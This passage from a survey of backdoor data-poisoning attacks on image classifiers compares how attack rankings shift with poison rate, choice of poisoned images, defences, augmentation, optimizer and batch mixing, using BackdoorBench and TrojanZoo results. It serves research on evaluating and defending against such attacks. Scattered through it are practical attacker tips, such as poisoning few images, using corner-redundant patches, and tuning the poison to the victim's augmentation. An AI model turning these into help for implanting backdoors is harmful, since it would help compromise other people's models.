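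The number of poisoned images matters as well as the poison rate, even though the weighting of p to 1 − p depends only on the rate. A pass through ImageNet contains about 26 times as many training steps as a pass through CIFAR-10, so at the same poison rate the network has many more chances to learn from poisoned images. More poisoned images also show the trigger on a greater variety of backgrounds. Papers should therefore report both the poison rate and the number of poisoned images, especially when they compare datasets of different sizes.

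### Choosing which images to poison

Most attacks choose the images to poison at random. In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested whether a more deliberate choice would help. They first trained a clean model and recorded how confident it was in each class for every training image. They then compared four ways of choosing:

- **Random:** any images, up to the poison rate.
- **Least confidence:** the images for which the model gives the true class the lowest score.
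- **Maximum entropy:** the images for which the model spreads its confidence most evenly over all the classes.
- **Minimum margin:** the images for which the model's two highest class scores are closest together.

An image that the model scores as 50% cat and 49% dog has a very small margin but fairly low entropy, because all the other classes share only 1%. An image scored at about 10% for each of ten classes also has a small margin, but its entropy is nearly the highest possible.

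Wu and colleagues ran BadNets, Blended, Low-Frequency and SSBA on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with each of four methods for choosing which images to poison. At a poison rate of 1%, random choice and minimum margin generally beat the other two. At 10%, most of the methods gave similar results, because the trigger appears on so many different images that it hardly matters which ones were chosen.

The poor results for least confidence and maximum entropy suggest that triggers work less well on difficult images, possibly because the network memorises unusual images individually instead of learning the trigger they share. An attack ranking at a 1% poison rate therefore partly reflects which images each attack poisoned. A benchmark can reduce this effect by giving every dirty-label attack the same images, or by repeating each attack with several random selections.

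### Ranking attacks by how much poison they need

We can rank attacks by how many poisoned images each needs to reach a given success rate, rather than by success rate at a fixed poison rate. This ranking matters to defenders because a low poison rate can still implant an effective backdoor while leaving too weak a signal for detectors, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* notes. It also separates attacks that all have success rates close to 100% at a high poison rate.

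The next table estimates the number of images needed on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, using the same kind of straight-line estimate between tested rates.

| Attack | Images for 50% ASR | Images for 90% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | Fewer than 50 | 220 |
| Label-Consistent | 340 | 500 |
| Low-Frequency | 130 | 820 |
| SIG | 70 | 1,100 |
| SSBA | 330 | 1,700 |
| Input-Aware | 80 | 2,400 |
| BadNets | 250 | 2,900 |
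| WaNet | 1,100 | More than 5,000 |

Ranking the attacks by the number of poisoned images they need to reach 90% ASR gives the same order as ranking them by ASR at a 5% poison rate, but makes the differences much easier to see. Blended's ASR is 11 points higher than BadNets' at a 5% poison rate, while BadNets needs about 13 times as many poisoned images as Blended to reach 90%.

The ranking also depends on the choice of 90% as the target success rate. Tau between the orders at 90% and 50% is only about 0.36. Label-Consistent comes second at 90% but sixth or seventh at 50%, because it has almost no effect below 250 images and then its success rate rises steeply. Input-Aware needs about 80 images to reach 50% but about 2,400 to reach 90%. An attacker who can try several times may care more about the 50% figure, while one who gets a single chance needs the 90% figure.

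The next table shows the lowest of the five tested poison rates at which each attack reaches 90% on CIFAR-10, for each of four networks. It leaves out the poorly trained EfficientNet-B3.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Label-Consistent | 1% | 10% | 5% | Not by 10% |
| Low-Frequency | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
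| SIG | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| SSBA | 5% | 10% | Not by 10% | Not by 10% |
| Input-Aware | 5% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| BadNets | 10% | 5% | 5% | Not by 10% |
| WaNet | Not by 10% | Not by 10% | Not by 10% | Not by 10% |

Blended and Label-Consistent appear to need unusually little poison on PreAct-ResNet18. SIG is the most predictable attack, needing a 5% poison rate to reach 90% attack success on every network. The 90% cut-off can exaggerate differences, though. BadNets narrowly misses it on DenseNet, with 89.68% at a 10% poison rate, as does WaNet on PreAct-ResNet18, with 89.73%. Input-Aware reaches 90.72% on MobileNet at a 1% poison rate but drops below 90% at both higher rates, so no single figure describes how much poison it needs there.

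Papers can also disagree widely about the poison rate an attack needs. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the lowest rate at which each of ten attacks exceeds 90% ASR. Its figures for BadNets (7%) and WaNet (10%) are close to the BackdoorBench estimates, but its figures for Blended (7%) and Label-Consistent (0.40%) are not. In BackdoorBench, at a poison rate of 0.5%, Blended reaches 93.30% ASR and Label-Consistent only 18.61%. Blended needs more than 17 times as much poison as Label-Consistent in *The Eminence in Shadow*, but less than half as much in BackdoorBench. Differences in trigger strength or training could explain this gap, so required poison rates are no easier to transfer between papers than success rates.

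### Attacks with five poisoned images

Feng and colleagues propose an attack of their own, Eminence, for poison rates of 0.01% or less. On CIFAR-10 that is five images. Like Blended, it lays a faint pattern over the whole image, but it computes the pattern in advance:

1. The attacker takes an already trained network and a small set of images from different classes.
2. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts the pattern until images from all classes have similar internal features once the pattern covers them.
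3. According to Feng and colleagues, these features end up in a thinly populated region between the classes, where a few training images can move the network's decision boundary.
4. The attacker adds the pattern to a handful of training images, with or without changing their labels to the target class.

They support the method with a mathematical argument. If k is the number of poisoned images and N is the size of the training set, the chance that the attack fails on a triggered image falls exponentially with k, while the loss of clean accuracy grows at most in proportion to k/N. The attack's success would then depend on the number of poisoned images, while the damage to accuracy would depend on the poison rate. The proof assumes that each poisoned image moves the decision boundary independently and that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction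 like a bowl. A deep network's training loss generally doesn't have this shape, so the argument gives a reason to expect the attack to work but doesn't guarantee it.

At a poison rate of 0.01% on CIFAR-10, Eminence reached an ASR of 99.0%. The next best attack, Narcissus, which also computes its trigger in advance, reached 39.1%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Eminence exceeded 99.8%, while most other attacks stayed below 1%.

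This is strong evidence that a computed trigger can work with very few poisoned images, but weaker evidence about the ranking. Feng and colleagues designed and tuned Eminence for this rate, whereas most of the competing attacks need much higher rates. The test also doesn't show how the attacks that failed rank against each other. Eminence's success still depended on trigger strength, rising from modest at a pattern opacity of 0.05 to close to 100% at 0.2.

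On Tiny ImageNet, where a 0.01% poison rate is ten images, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 7.6 points on the three convolutional networks. This is harder to explain, because by the paper's own argument so few images should cause almost no damage. The drop may come from other differences between the clean and poisoned training runs, in which case the comparison doesn't measure only the effect of the poison.

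## Why more poison can weaken an attack once a defence is applied

Poisoning more images usually makes a backdoor stronger, but it can also make the backdoor easier to remove. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that after some defences the attack success rate rises with the poison rate and then drops sharply. Four defences show this pattern. Each starts from the finished model and a small set of clean images, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 of the 50,000 training images:

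- Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images.
- Fine-pruning removes inactive neurons before fine-tuning.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to respond internally as the copy does.
- Neural Cleanse repairs the model only if its search finds a suspected trigger.

Filtering defences work on the training data instead. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures delete the images they find suspicious, then train a new model on what remains. After these defences, attack success mostly keeps rising. The table shows three attacks on CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, from the 2022 supplement:

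| Attack and defence | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, fine-tuning | 38.99% | 81.77% | 88.17% | 96.42% | 2.37% |
| Label-Consistent, fine-tuning | 4.21% | 10.82% | 87.16% | 96.34% | 11.34% |
| SSBA, fine-tuning | 1.41% | 27.97% | 61.32% | 87.46% | 74.79% |
| SIG, Activation Clustering | 40.09% | 65.29% | 74.81% | 93.32% | 94.61% |
| Label-Consistent, Activation Clustering | 4.53% | 7.31% | 12.12% | 97.29% | 98.97% |
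| SSBA, Activation Clustering | 2.33% | 9.72% | 27.92% | 92.64% | 96.23% |

After fine-tuning, SIG beats SSBA by 9 points at a 5% poison rate but loses to it by 72 points at 10%. Without a defence, SIG is slightly ahead at both rates. Across all eight attacks, nine of the 28 pairs change order between 5% and 10% after fine-tuning, so Kendall's tau is 0.36, compared with 0.89 without a defence.

A benchmark that tests only at a 10% poison rate would therefore rank SIG sixth of eight after fine-tuning. An attacker who expected fine-tuning could poison 5% of the images instead, and SIG would then rank second.

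Wu and colleagues repeated the PreAct-ResNet18 experiments with five random seeds, testing three of the four defences above (all except NAD) and four others. The curves kept almost the same shape and most varied little between seeds, so the fall at high poison rates isn't due to one unusual run.

Neural Cleanse was an exception, because its search found a backdoor in some runs and not in others. In the main results, Input-Aware scores 90.20% after Neural Cleanse at a 5% poison rate, the same as without a defence, but 0.76% at a 10% rate. Neural Cleanse evidently found nothing to repair in the 5% model. A fall like this may reflect one lucky search rather than a gradual effect of the extra poison.

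### Why attacks keep rising after filtering

Wu and colleagues suggest that filters miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. Spectral Signatures shows how this could happen. BackdoorBench sets the method's cut-off at the 85th percentile, so if the cut-off is applied within each class, the filter deletes the most unusual 15% of that class. At a 10% poison rate, a dirty-label attack can leave 10,000 images labelled "airplane", half of them poisoned. Even if all 1,500 images the filter then deletes are poisoned, 3,500 poisoned ones remain.

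At a 1% poison rate, the filter could delete all 500 poisoned images, because its limit is 15% of the 5,500 images labelled "airplane", or 825. But BadNets still scores 74.20% after filtering, almost the same as the 74.73% without a defence. The fixed limit can explain why filtering fails at high poison rates, but at low rates the filter may also delete the wrong images.

Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense learns features without labels, then discards the labels of high-loss images. After this defence, SSBA's success rate rises from 11.34% at a 5% poison rate to 99.51% at 10%, while Label-Consistent's falls from 5.83% to zero. So even after a defence that filters, success doesn't rise with the poison rate for every attack.

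Attack success also mostly rises with the poison rate after CLP, a defence that uses no data and prunes neurons based on their weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that more poison involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes the backdoor harder to prune without losing clean accuracy. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), which introduced CLP, found that the poison rate had little effect. Its worst result was for a clean-label attack at a 1% poison rate, with an ASR of about 10% in the text but 2.84% in the results table.

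### How well the model fits the tuning images

Wu and colleagues explain the fall after fine-tuning by how well the poisoned model already classifies the clean tuning images. For the Label-Consistent attack, the model's accuracy on those images before fine-tuning was 99% at a 5% poison rate but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning changes a model little if it already classifies nearly all the images correctly, so the backdoor survives. More mistakes lead to larger changes, which may remove the backdoor.

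This is plausible because an image affects training more when the model gives its true class a low probability. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − q, where q is that probability. The size is 0.01 when q is 0.99 and 0.95 when q is 0.05, a 95-fold difference. A few hundred misclassified images can therefore outweigh a much larger number that the model classifies confidently and correctly.

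Fine-tuning also changed the neurons' average activations on triggered images much more at a 10% poison rate than at 5%, as this explanation predicts. But both measurements come from the Label-Consistent attack, and clean-label attacks have a special effect on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate.

### Whether clean-label attacks cause their own fall

At a 10% poison rate, Label-Consistent and SIG leave no clean airplanes in the training set, so the model barely recognises them in testing. Fine-tuning then introduces clean airplanes, which the model must learn almost from scratch. The sharp fall might be due to the lack of clean airplanes in the original training data rather than the high poison rate itself.

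The accuracy figures fit this rival explanation well. Of the 2,500 tuning images, about 250 should be airplanes. An accuracy of 92% instead of 99% means 200 mistakes instead of 25, and airplanes alone could account for all 175 additional mistakes. Fine-tuning also raises clean accuracy from 84.59% to 90.83% for Label-Consistent and from 84.48% to 90.80% for SIG. At a 5% poison rate, when half of the airplanes are still clean, fine-tuning slightly lowers clean accuracy for both attacks.

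The rival explanation can't account for falls in ASR with dirty-label attacks, because these attacks leave most genuine images of the target class unaltered. The next table shows the change in ASR after fine-tuning, in percentage points, when the poison rate rises from 5% to 10%. It again leaves out the poorly trained EfficientNet-B3.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV3-Large |
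|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (clean-label) | −94.1 | +9.9 | −71.2 | −6.9 |
| Label-Consistent (clean-label) | −85.0 | −2.8 | +3.0 | −12.6 |
| Blended | −2.7 | +3.9 | +1.1 | −11.2 |
| Low-Frequency | −15.2 | +7.0 | +0.4 | +4.2 |
| SSBA | −12.7 | +18.1 | +11.3 | +1.1 |
| BadNets | −3.0 | −25.1 | +3.1 | −5.7 |
| Input-Aware | −87.6 | −54.3 | −17.0 | −1.9 |
| WaNet | −14.2 | +28.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

On PreAct-ResNet18, every attack falls, but the four attacks that poison data and change labels lose only 3 to 15 points, while the two clean-label attacks lose 85 or more. On DenseNet, SIG collapses while those four attacks all rise slightly. Fine-pruning on PreAct-ResNet18 gives a similar split. Label-Consistent drops from 96.71% to 0.44% and SIG from 99.79% to 26.20%, but BadNets rises from 17.47% to 57.13%. So the lack of clean airplanes probably explains much of the steepest falls among data-poisoning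 attacks.

They don't explain every result, though. On VGG-19, fine-tuning raises SIG's clean accuracy from 81.69% to 86.89%, recovering much of what was lost, but the attack still succeeds 98.16% of the time. Relearning airplanes evidently doesn't always remove the backdoor. On MobileNet, SIG's success rate after fine-tuning falls from 56.01% at a 1% poison rate to 9.37% at 5%, when the training set still contains 2,500 clean airplanes. With NAD on PreAct-ResNet18, the success rate of Low-Frequency, a dirty-label attack, also drops from 94.23% to 47.83%.

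Input-Aware weakens on all four networks and almost disappears on PreAct-ResNet18, even though it's a dirty-label attack. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Its audit found that BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate while training Input-Aware and WaNet models, which leaves them with unusually low clean accuracy. At a 10% poison rate, fine-tuning then raises the accuracy of these models, and of others whose accuracy the attack reduced, to between 90.0% and 93.5%.

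But the schedule is the same at every poison rate, so it can't explain why Input-Aware fails only at 10%. Its clean accuracy before fine-tuning is 90.66% at a 0.5% poison rate and 90.67% at 10%, and fine-tuning raises both to about 93%. The ASR after fine-tuning, however, is 75.64% at the 0.5% rate and 1.72% at 10%. If test accuracy is a fair guide to how well the model fits the tuning images, that fit alone can't determine whether the backdoor survives.

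Whether more poison strengthens or weakens an attack after a defence can also depend on the network. After NAD, BadNets' attack success rate on DenseNet rises with each increase in poison rate, reaching 18.31% at a 5% poison rate and 68.73% at 10%. On VGG-19, it climbs to 74.51% at 5% and then falls to 38.17% at 10%. The fall on PreAct-ResNet18 is therefore not a general effect of fine-tuning on attacks.

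### Separate and tangled features

A second study showed more clearly that dirty-label attacks can weaken under a defence as the poison rate rises. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested three dirty-label attacks (BadNets, Blended and SSBA) and the clean-label attack Label-Consistent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Ordinary fine-tuning worked against the dirty-label attacks at poison rates of 10% and 20%, but generally failed at 5% and below. It did work against SSBA at 0.5%, partly because the attack was already weak before fine-tuning.

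Fine-tuning already worked against Label-Consistent at a 5% poison rate, when half of the airplane images had no trigger. A lack of clean images therefore can't explain this study's results, even for its clean-label attack. In BackdoorBench, however, Label-Consistent still scores 96.34% after fine-tuning at the same poison rate.

Min and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on the features the network computes before its last layer. When they plotted these features for Blended, triggered images formed a separate group from real images of the target class, airplanes, at a 10% poison rate, but mixed with them at 1%. When the features overlap, the last layer can't easily stop classifying triggered images as airplanes without also misclassifying real airplanes.

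Such a plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and can mislead, but two experiments support the idea. At high poison rates, retraining only the last layer reduced every attack's success rate to below 5%, which would be difficult if real and triggered airplanes had the same features. The second experiment, at low poison rates, replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and retrained everything before it, which forces the features to change. Averaged over the four attacks at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, this cut the attack success rate from 89.94% to 15.11%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 74.36%.

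The two studies still disagree about which attacks survive. The table compares them at a 1% poison rate:

| Attack | BackdoorBench, no defence | BackdoorBench, fine-tuned | Min and colleagues, no defence | Min and colleagues, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 94.88% | 91.96% | 98.12% | 82.36% |
| Label-Consistent | 90.63% | 87.16% | 99.16% | 94.83% |
| SSBA | 73.44% | 61.32% | 79.54% | 30.16% |
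| BadNets | 74.73% | 10.36% | 100% | 99.83% |

BadNets ranks last after fine-tuning in BackdoorBench but first in the study by Min and colleagues, and tau between the two fine-tuned rankings is −0.33. BadNets is also much stronger before fine-tuning in the second study, so differences in the trigger or training probably contribute. The studies also disagree about Blended at a 10% poison rate. Min and colleagues could remove it, but it still scores 96.11% in BackdoorBench.

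Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. Fine-tuning reduced BadNets to about 1.5% in BackdoorBench's framework at a 10% poison rate, but left it at 37% in their own ResNet-18 setup at 5%. This is consistent with the idea that less poison is harder to remove, but the network and training also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the poison rate.

### Finding poisoned images and neurons

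Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) gives a more direct example of how extra poison can help a defender. It isolates the 1% of training images that the network learns fastest, or 500 on CIFAR-10, and makes the network unlearn them. For the Label-Consistent attack, Wu and colleagues found that none of these 500 images were poisoned at a 5% poison rate, while all 500 were poisoned at 10%. The attack's 2022 success rates after ABL match this, at 99.37% for the 5% poison rate and 0.00% for the 10% rate.

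At the 5% rate, 500 images picked at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. Finding none means that the poisoned images were harder to learn than many clean ones, probably because Label-Consistent disturbs them. At 10%, every airplane carries the same patch, which makes the whole class easy to learn. The lack of clean airplanes may therefore contribute here too, but two dirty-label attacks show the same collapse, with Low-Frequency falling from 98.02% to 0.21% and WaNet from 95.20% to 0.00%.

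Input-Aware stays above 90% at both rates. BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA are already below 0.1% at a 5% poison rate, so their order after ABL isn't informative at that rate. ABL is also erratic when there is little poison, and its results varied widely in the five-seed repetition. At a 0.1% poison rate, there are only 50 poisoned images, so at least 450 of the 500 images ABL isolates must be clean.

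Wu and colleagues report that Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removed 328 neurons from the SIG model at a 5% poison rate and 466 at 10%. They suggest that more poison makes the backdoor more pronounced and its neurons easier to identify. After pruning, triggered images still clustered at 5% but had separated at 10%.

The 2022 success rates only partly fit this account. After ANP, SIG's success rate is 23.63% at a 1% poison rate, 0.21% at 5% and 0.01% at 10%. Most of the fall therefore happens at poison rates below the two for which neurons were counted. Blended gives better evidence that the effect extends to dirty-label attacks, since its success rate after ANP falls steadily from 53.54% at a 0.5% poison rate to 2.19% at 10%.

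Higher poison rates also help the defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which adds a branch to the network during training to absorb the backdoor before the main network learns it. The branch captures the backdoor faster as the poison rate rises, and the defence still works at 50%.

A higher poison rate also helps detectors that examine trained models. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, raising the poison rate to 10% on CIFAR-10 made WaNet, Input-Aware, Label-Consistent and BppAttack much easier to detect. At that rate, one existing detector caught 98% of WaNet models but only 66% of BppAttack models, so some attacks are still harder to detect than others.

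## Effects of the training recipe

Fine-tuning a trained model can change how attacks rank, and so can the augmentation, optimizer, starting weights and method of grouping images into batches used in the original training.

### What cropping and flipping do to a trigger

On CIFAR-10, the usual augmentation pads each image with four blank pixels on every side, cuts a random 32 × 32 window from the resulting 40 × 40 image, and mirrors half of the images left to right. The label stays the same.

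Random cropping leaves a cat recognizable but can remove a 3 × 3 patch in the bottom right corner. The crop window has nine possible vertical positions. Five keep the patch's full height, two keep part of it and two remove it completely. The same is true horizontally, so the whole patch remains in (5/9)² = 30.9% of crops and is completely lost in 1 − (7/9)² = 39.5%. The other 29.6% keep a fragment. Mirroring then moves half of the remaining patches to the left side.

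If the attacker poisons 5,000 images, about 2,000 of them show no trace of the trigger in a typical epoch but still carry the label "airplane", so the network trains on them as ordinary mislabelled images. Cropping removes much less of a pattern that covers the whole image. Even the worst crop keeps 28 × 28 of its 32 × 32 pixels, or 77%, and the average crop keeps 87%. Mirroring reverses the pattern but removes none of it.

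This fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that augmentation makes networks learn BadNets images slowly, although they didn't test BadNets without augmentation. If they are right, weaker augmentation or longer training should help BadNets more than Blended.

Attackers can also work around the problem by putting a patch in all four corners, because a shift that cuts off the patch in one corner leaves the one in the opposite corner whole. An attacker who runs the training can instead add the trigger after augmentation.

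### Adding augmentation and changing the optimizer

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested augmentation more directly. Their rebuilt versions of the original experiments used none, so they trained the victims' networks again with random crops and flips. For Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, which earlier papers had tested only with Adam, they tried both Adam and SGD. These are the success rates over 100 trials:

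| Method | Trigger | Rebuilt original test | Augmentation, Adam | Augmentation, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | No | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex Polytope | No | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | Yes | 86% | Not reported | 1% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Yes | 69% | Not reported | 11% |

The paper's text gives 19.09% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope with SGD, but either figure is far below the original 88%.

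Changing the training recipe turns Clean Label Backdoor's 17-point lead over Hidden Trigger Backdoor into a 10-point deficit. Both attacks largely fail after the change, with only 12 successes in 200 trials, so the result shows that Clean Label Backdoor's lead depended on the recipe but not that Hidden Trigger Backdoor is better.

The Hidden Trigger result shows the effect of augmentation most clearly, because the original network already used SGD and normalisation, which rescales the colour channels of the input, and augmentation was the only change. Attack success fell by 58 points. Cropping can't have removed the patch, because this attack never puts the patch in the training images. Augmentation more likely weakened the attack by changing what the network learned. The network's accuracy on clean test images rose from 77.35% to 84.30%, which may mean that its internal features became more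 general. The attack works by matching those features, and this may be harder when they are more general.

Clean Label Backdoor does put its patch in the training images, so cropping may explain part of its collapse. But augmentation doesn't stop every version of this attack. In BackdoorBench, which also augments its training images, the closely related Label-Consistent attack reaches 90.63% on PreAct-ResNet18 with the same number of poisoned images (500).

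The evidence on optimizers is weaker. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their comparison supports this for only one of two methods. With augmentation on, switching from Adam to SGD lowers Convex Polytope's success rate by 25 points and raises Feature Collision's by 9, though the rise could be due to chance. The two methods are nearly level with Adam, but Feature Collision leads by 39 points with SGD.

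Even this reversal is weak evidence about backdoor attacks, since neither method uses a trigger. It is also unclear exactly what the Adam figure measures, because Convex Polytope's test uses a ResNet-18, but the paper's list of trained CIFAR-10 networks includes no ResNet-18 trained with Adam.

### Stronger augmentation

Mixup and CutMix combine two training images into one. Mixup averages them pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion:

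x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto the other and divides the label according to area.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) tested both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The backdoor attack added a 4 × 4 patch to images of the target class without changing their labels. One version put the patch on every image of that class (a 10% poison rate), and the other put it on a tenth of them (1%). The paper also tested Witches' Brew, the triggerless method, at a poison rate of 1%.

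| Training | Patch, 10% poison | Patch, 1% poison | Witches' Brew, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 57% | 90% |
| Mixup | 100% | 42% | 45% |
| CutMix | 36% | 23% | 75% |

With a 10% poison rate, the patch attack beats Witches' Brew by 55 points under mixup but loses by 39 under CutMix, though Witches' Brew uses a different rate in this comparison. When both attacks use a 1% rate, Witches' Brew stays ahead, and its lead shrinks from 33 points to 3 with mixup and grows to 52 with CutMix. The patch results are averages of four runs and the Witches' Brew results are averages of 20, so small gaps are unreliable, but the two augmentations clearly affect the attacks differently.

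CutMix works better than mixup against a small patch because it can separate the patch from the target label. The patch fills 16 of 1,024 pixels, so a pasted rectangle can cover it completely while the image keeps most of its target label. Mixup makes the patch fainter and reduces the target label's share by the same factor, so the patch and label remain associated. Witches' Brew spreads faint changes over whole images, and mixup works better against it. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that this is because mixup makes the network behave smoothly between training images, which makes it harder for the attack to change the prediction for one image alone.

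CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94% at the 10% poison rate. This mostly repairs the damage a clean-label attack does on CIFAR-10 when it leaves no clean images of the target class. At the 1% rate, where some clean images of that class remain, CutMix raised clean accuracy by only 1 point.

An attacker who knows which augmentation the victim uses can compute the poison on networks trained with the same augmentation. When Borgnia and colleagues did this for the Witches' Brew attack, its success rose from 45% to 72% under mixup but fell from 75% to 60% under CutMix. Mixup therefore protected better than CutMix against the unprepared attacker but worse against the prepared one, though only by 12 points.

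The study includes only one backdoor, so its results can't rank backdoors. Comparing BadNets with Blended would test whether CutMix works by separating a patch from its label. If it does, CutMix should weaken Blended less than BadNets, because almost any piece of a Blended image contains part of the trigger.

### Optimizers and regularisation

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evaluation of how the choice of optimizer, such as SGD or Adam, affects backdoors, and left the question to future work. In 2023, a review of trigger characteristics by Abad and colleagues compared earlier systematic evaluations by dataset, network, trigger and poison rate, but not by optimizer or augmentation.

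Borgnia and colleagues tested differentially private SGD, which adds random noise to the gradients to limit how much any single image can influence the model. With enough noise, it cut the success of Witches' Brew from 90% to 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.08% to 81.62%. An attacker who planned for the noise still succeeded 40% of the time. The optimizer can therefore make a large difference to poisoning, but this one is a defence that greatly reduces accuracy, not a routine alternative to standard optimizers.

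Truong and colleagues did study regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tuned it on a poisoned set of flower photographs, with a black square as the trigger. They trained 50 models for each method, ten for each of the five possible target classes, and compared four methods with ordinary training:

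- **Logit squeezing** penalises large output scores.
- **Contrastive loss** pulls the internal features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
- **Soft nearest neighbours loss** adds a penalty based on distances between the features of all images in a batch.
- **Manifold mixup** works like mixup, but on internal features instead of pixels.

The first three lowered the average attack success rate. Soft nearest neighbours loss lowered it the most, from 82% to 51%, but its results also varied most between runs. Manifold mixup didn't lower it by a comparable amount. This agrees with the study by Borgnia and colleagues, in which ordinary mixup failed against a patch at the higher poison rate.

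This experiment measured how regularisation changes the score of only one trigger, so it can't show how regularisation changes a ranking. Evidence on rankings is also missing for weight decay, the most common form of regularisation, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. BackdoorBench sets weight decay at 0.0005 and TrojanZoo at 0.0002, but neither suite's comparison of attacks isolates the effect of that difference.

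### How the poison enters each batch

A network learns from small groups of images called batches and adjusts its weights after each one. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of combining triggered and clean images. Dataset-level mixing shuffles all the images together, so the number of triggered images varies from batch to batch. Batch-level mixing adds triggered images to every batch. Loss-level mixing averages the loss on triggered and clean images separately, then adds the two averages after multiplying the triggered one by λ = 0.01.

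| Attack | Dataset-level | Batch-level | Loss-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 92.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Latent Backdoor | 99.6% | 100.0% | 33.6% |
| TrojanNN | 72.2% | 91.5% | 22.9% |
| Reflection | 46.2% | 79.2% | 18.1% |
| BadNets | 59.3% | 72.4% | 21.6% |

IMC and Latent Backdoor tie under batch-level mixing. Latent Backdoor leads by 7.6 points under dataset-level mixing, and IMC leads by 62.9 points under loss-level mixing. Reflection trails BadNets by 13.1 points in the first column but leads it by 6.8 in the second. The caption describes the trigger as opaque, but this is probably wrong, because the batch-level scores match those reported elsewhere in the paper for an opacity of 0.2.

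Random shuffling spreads triggered images unevenly across batches. At a poison rate of 1% and a batch size of 128, the average batch has 1.28 triggered images, but 28% of batches have none and 14% have three or more. Pang and colleagues think this lowers the quality of training. They add that their batch-level method always puts a triggered image in the same batch as its clean original. The trigger is then the only difference between two images with different labels, so the network can easily pick it out.

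For loss-level mixing, they offer an explanation based on the learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each step. In this experiment λ multiplies the triggered part of the loss, whereas in their general formula it multiplies the clean part:

L = L_clean + λ L_poison

Δ = lr · ∂L_clean/∂θ + lr · λ · ∂L_poison/∂θ

Here θ is the weights, Δ is the size and direction of the step before the optimizer subtracts it, and lr is the learning rate. The triggered images therefore have an effective learning rate of lr · λ. With TrojanZoo's default learning rate of 0.01, the effective rate is 0.0001, a hundredth of the rate for clean images.

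The formula is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the table. If 1% of a batch carries the trigger and training averages the loss over all the images, the result is 0.99 times the clean loss plus 0.01 times the triggered loss, so triggered images have almost the same small weight as in loss-level mixing. Something else must account for the gap between 72.4% and 21.6% for BadNets. It could be the pairing of images, or the batch-level code may give triggered images more weight than their nominal share.

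IMC adjusts its trigger with a separate optimizer that has its own step size. This is probably why slow learning in the network does not weaken the attack, since the optimizer can find a pattern to which the network already responds.

Only an attacker who controls training can choose between these methods. An attacker who only plants images in a public dataset has to accept the victim's shuffling, which is dataset-level mixing. For that attacker, BadNets' 59.3% is a better guide than the 72.4% in TrojanZoo's main comparisons.

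### Starting from a clean model or from scratch

TrojanZoo's attackers normally retrain a clean network, but Pang and colleagues also tried training the backdoored network from random weights:

| Attack | ASR, retrained | ASR, from scratch | Clean accuracy lost, retrained | Clean accuracy lost, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
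| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 98.9% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 81.2% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 76.9% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |

No two attacks swap places in the ranking when the model is trained from scratch instead of retrained from a clean one. Training from scratch raises the three lower scores by 2 to 7.4 points. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that retraining searches for a backdoored model near the clean model, while training from a random start may lead to a better solution elsewhere.

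The training recipe affects how we might break the tie for first place. If we break it by lost accuracy, Latent Backdoor clearly beats IMC after retraining, with a loss of 0.5 points compared with 2.8. When the model is trained from scratch, the two are almost equal.

Starting weights matter much more when the poison itself arrives during fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-100 images and then tuned them on CIFAR-10 data that contained the poison. They report that every method except Convex Polytope did worse than in its original test. But the original tests of the other three used different networks, so part of the difference comes from the architecture. A separate experiment, which kept each method's original recipe and changed only the network to a ResNet-18, gives a fairer baseline:

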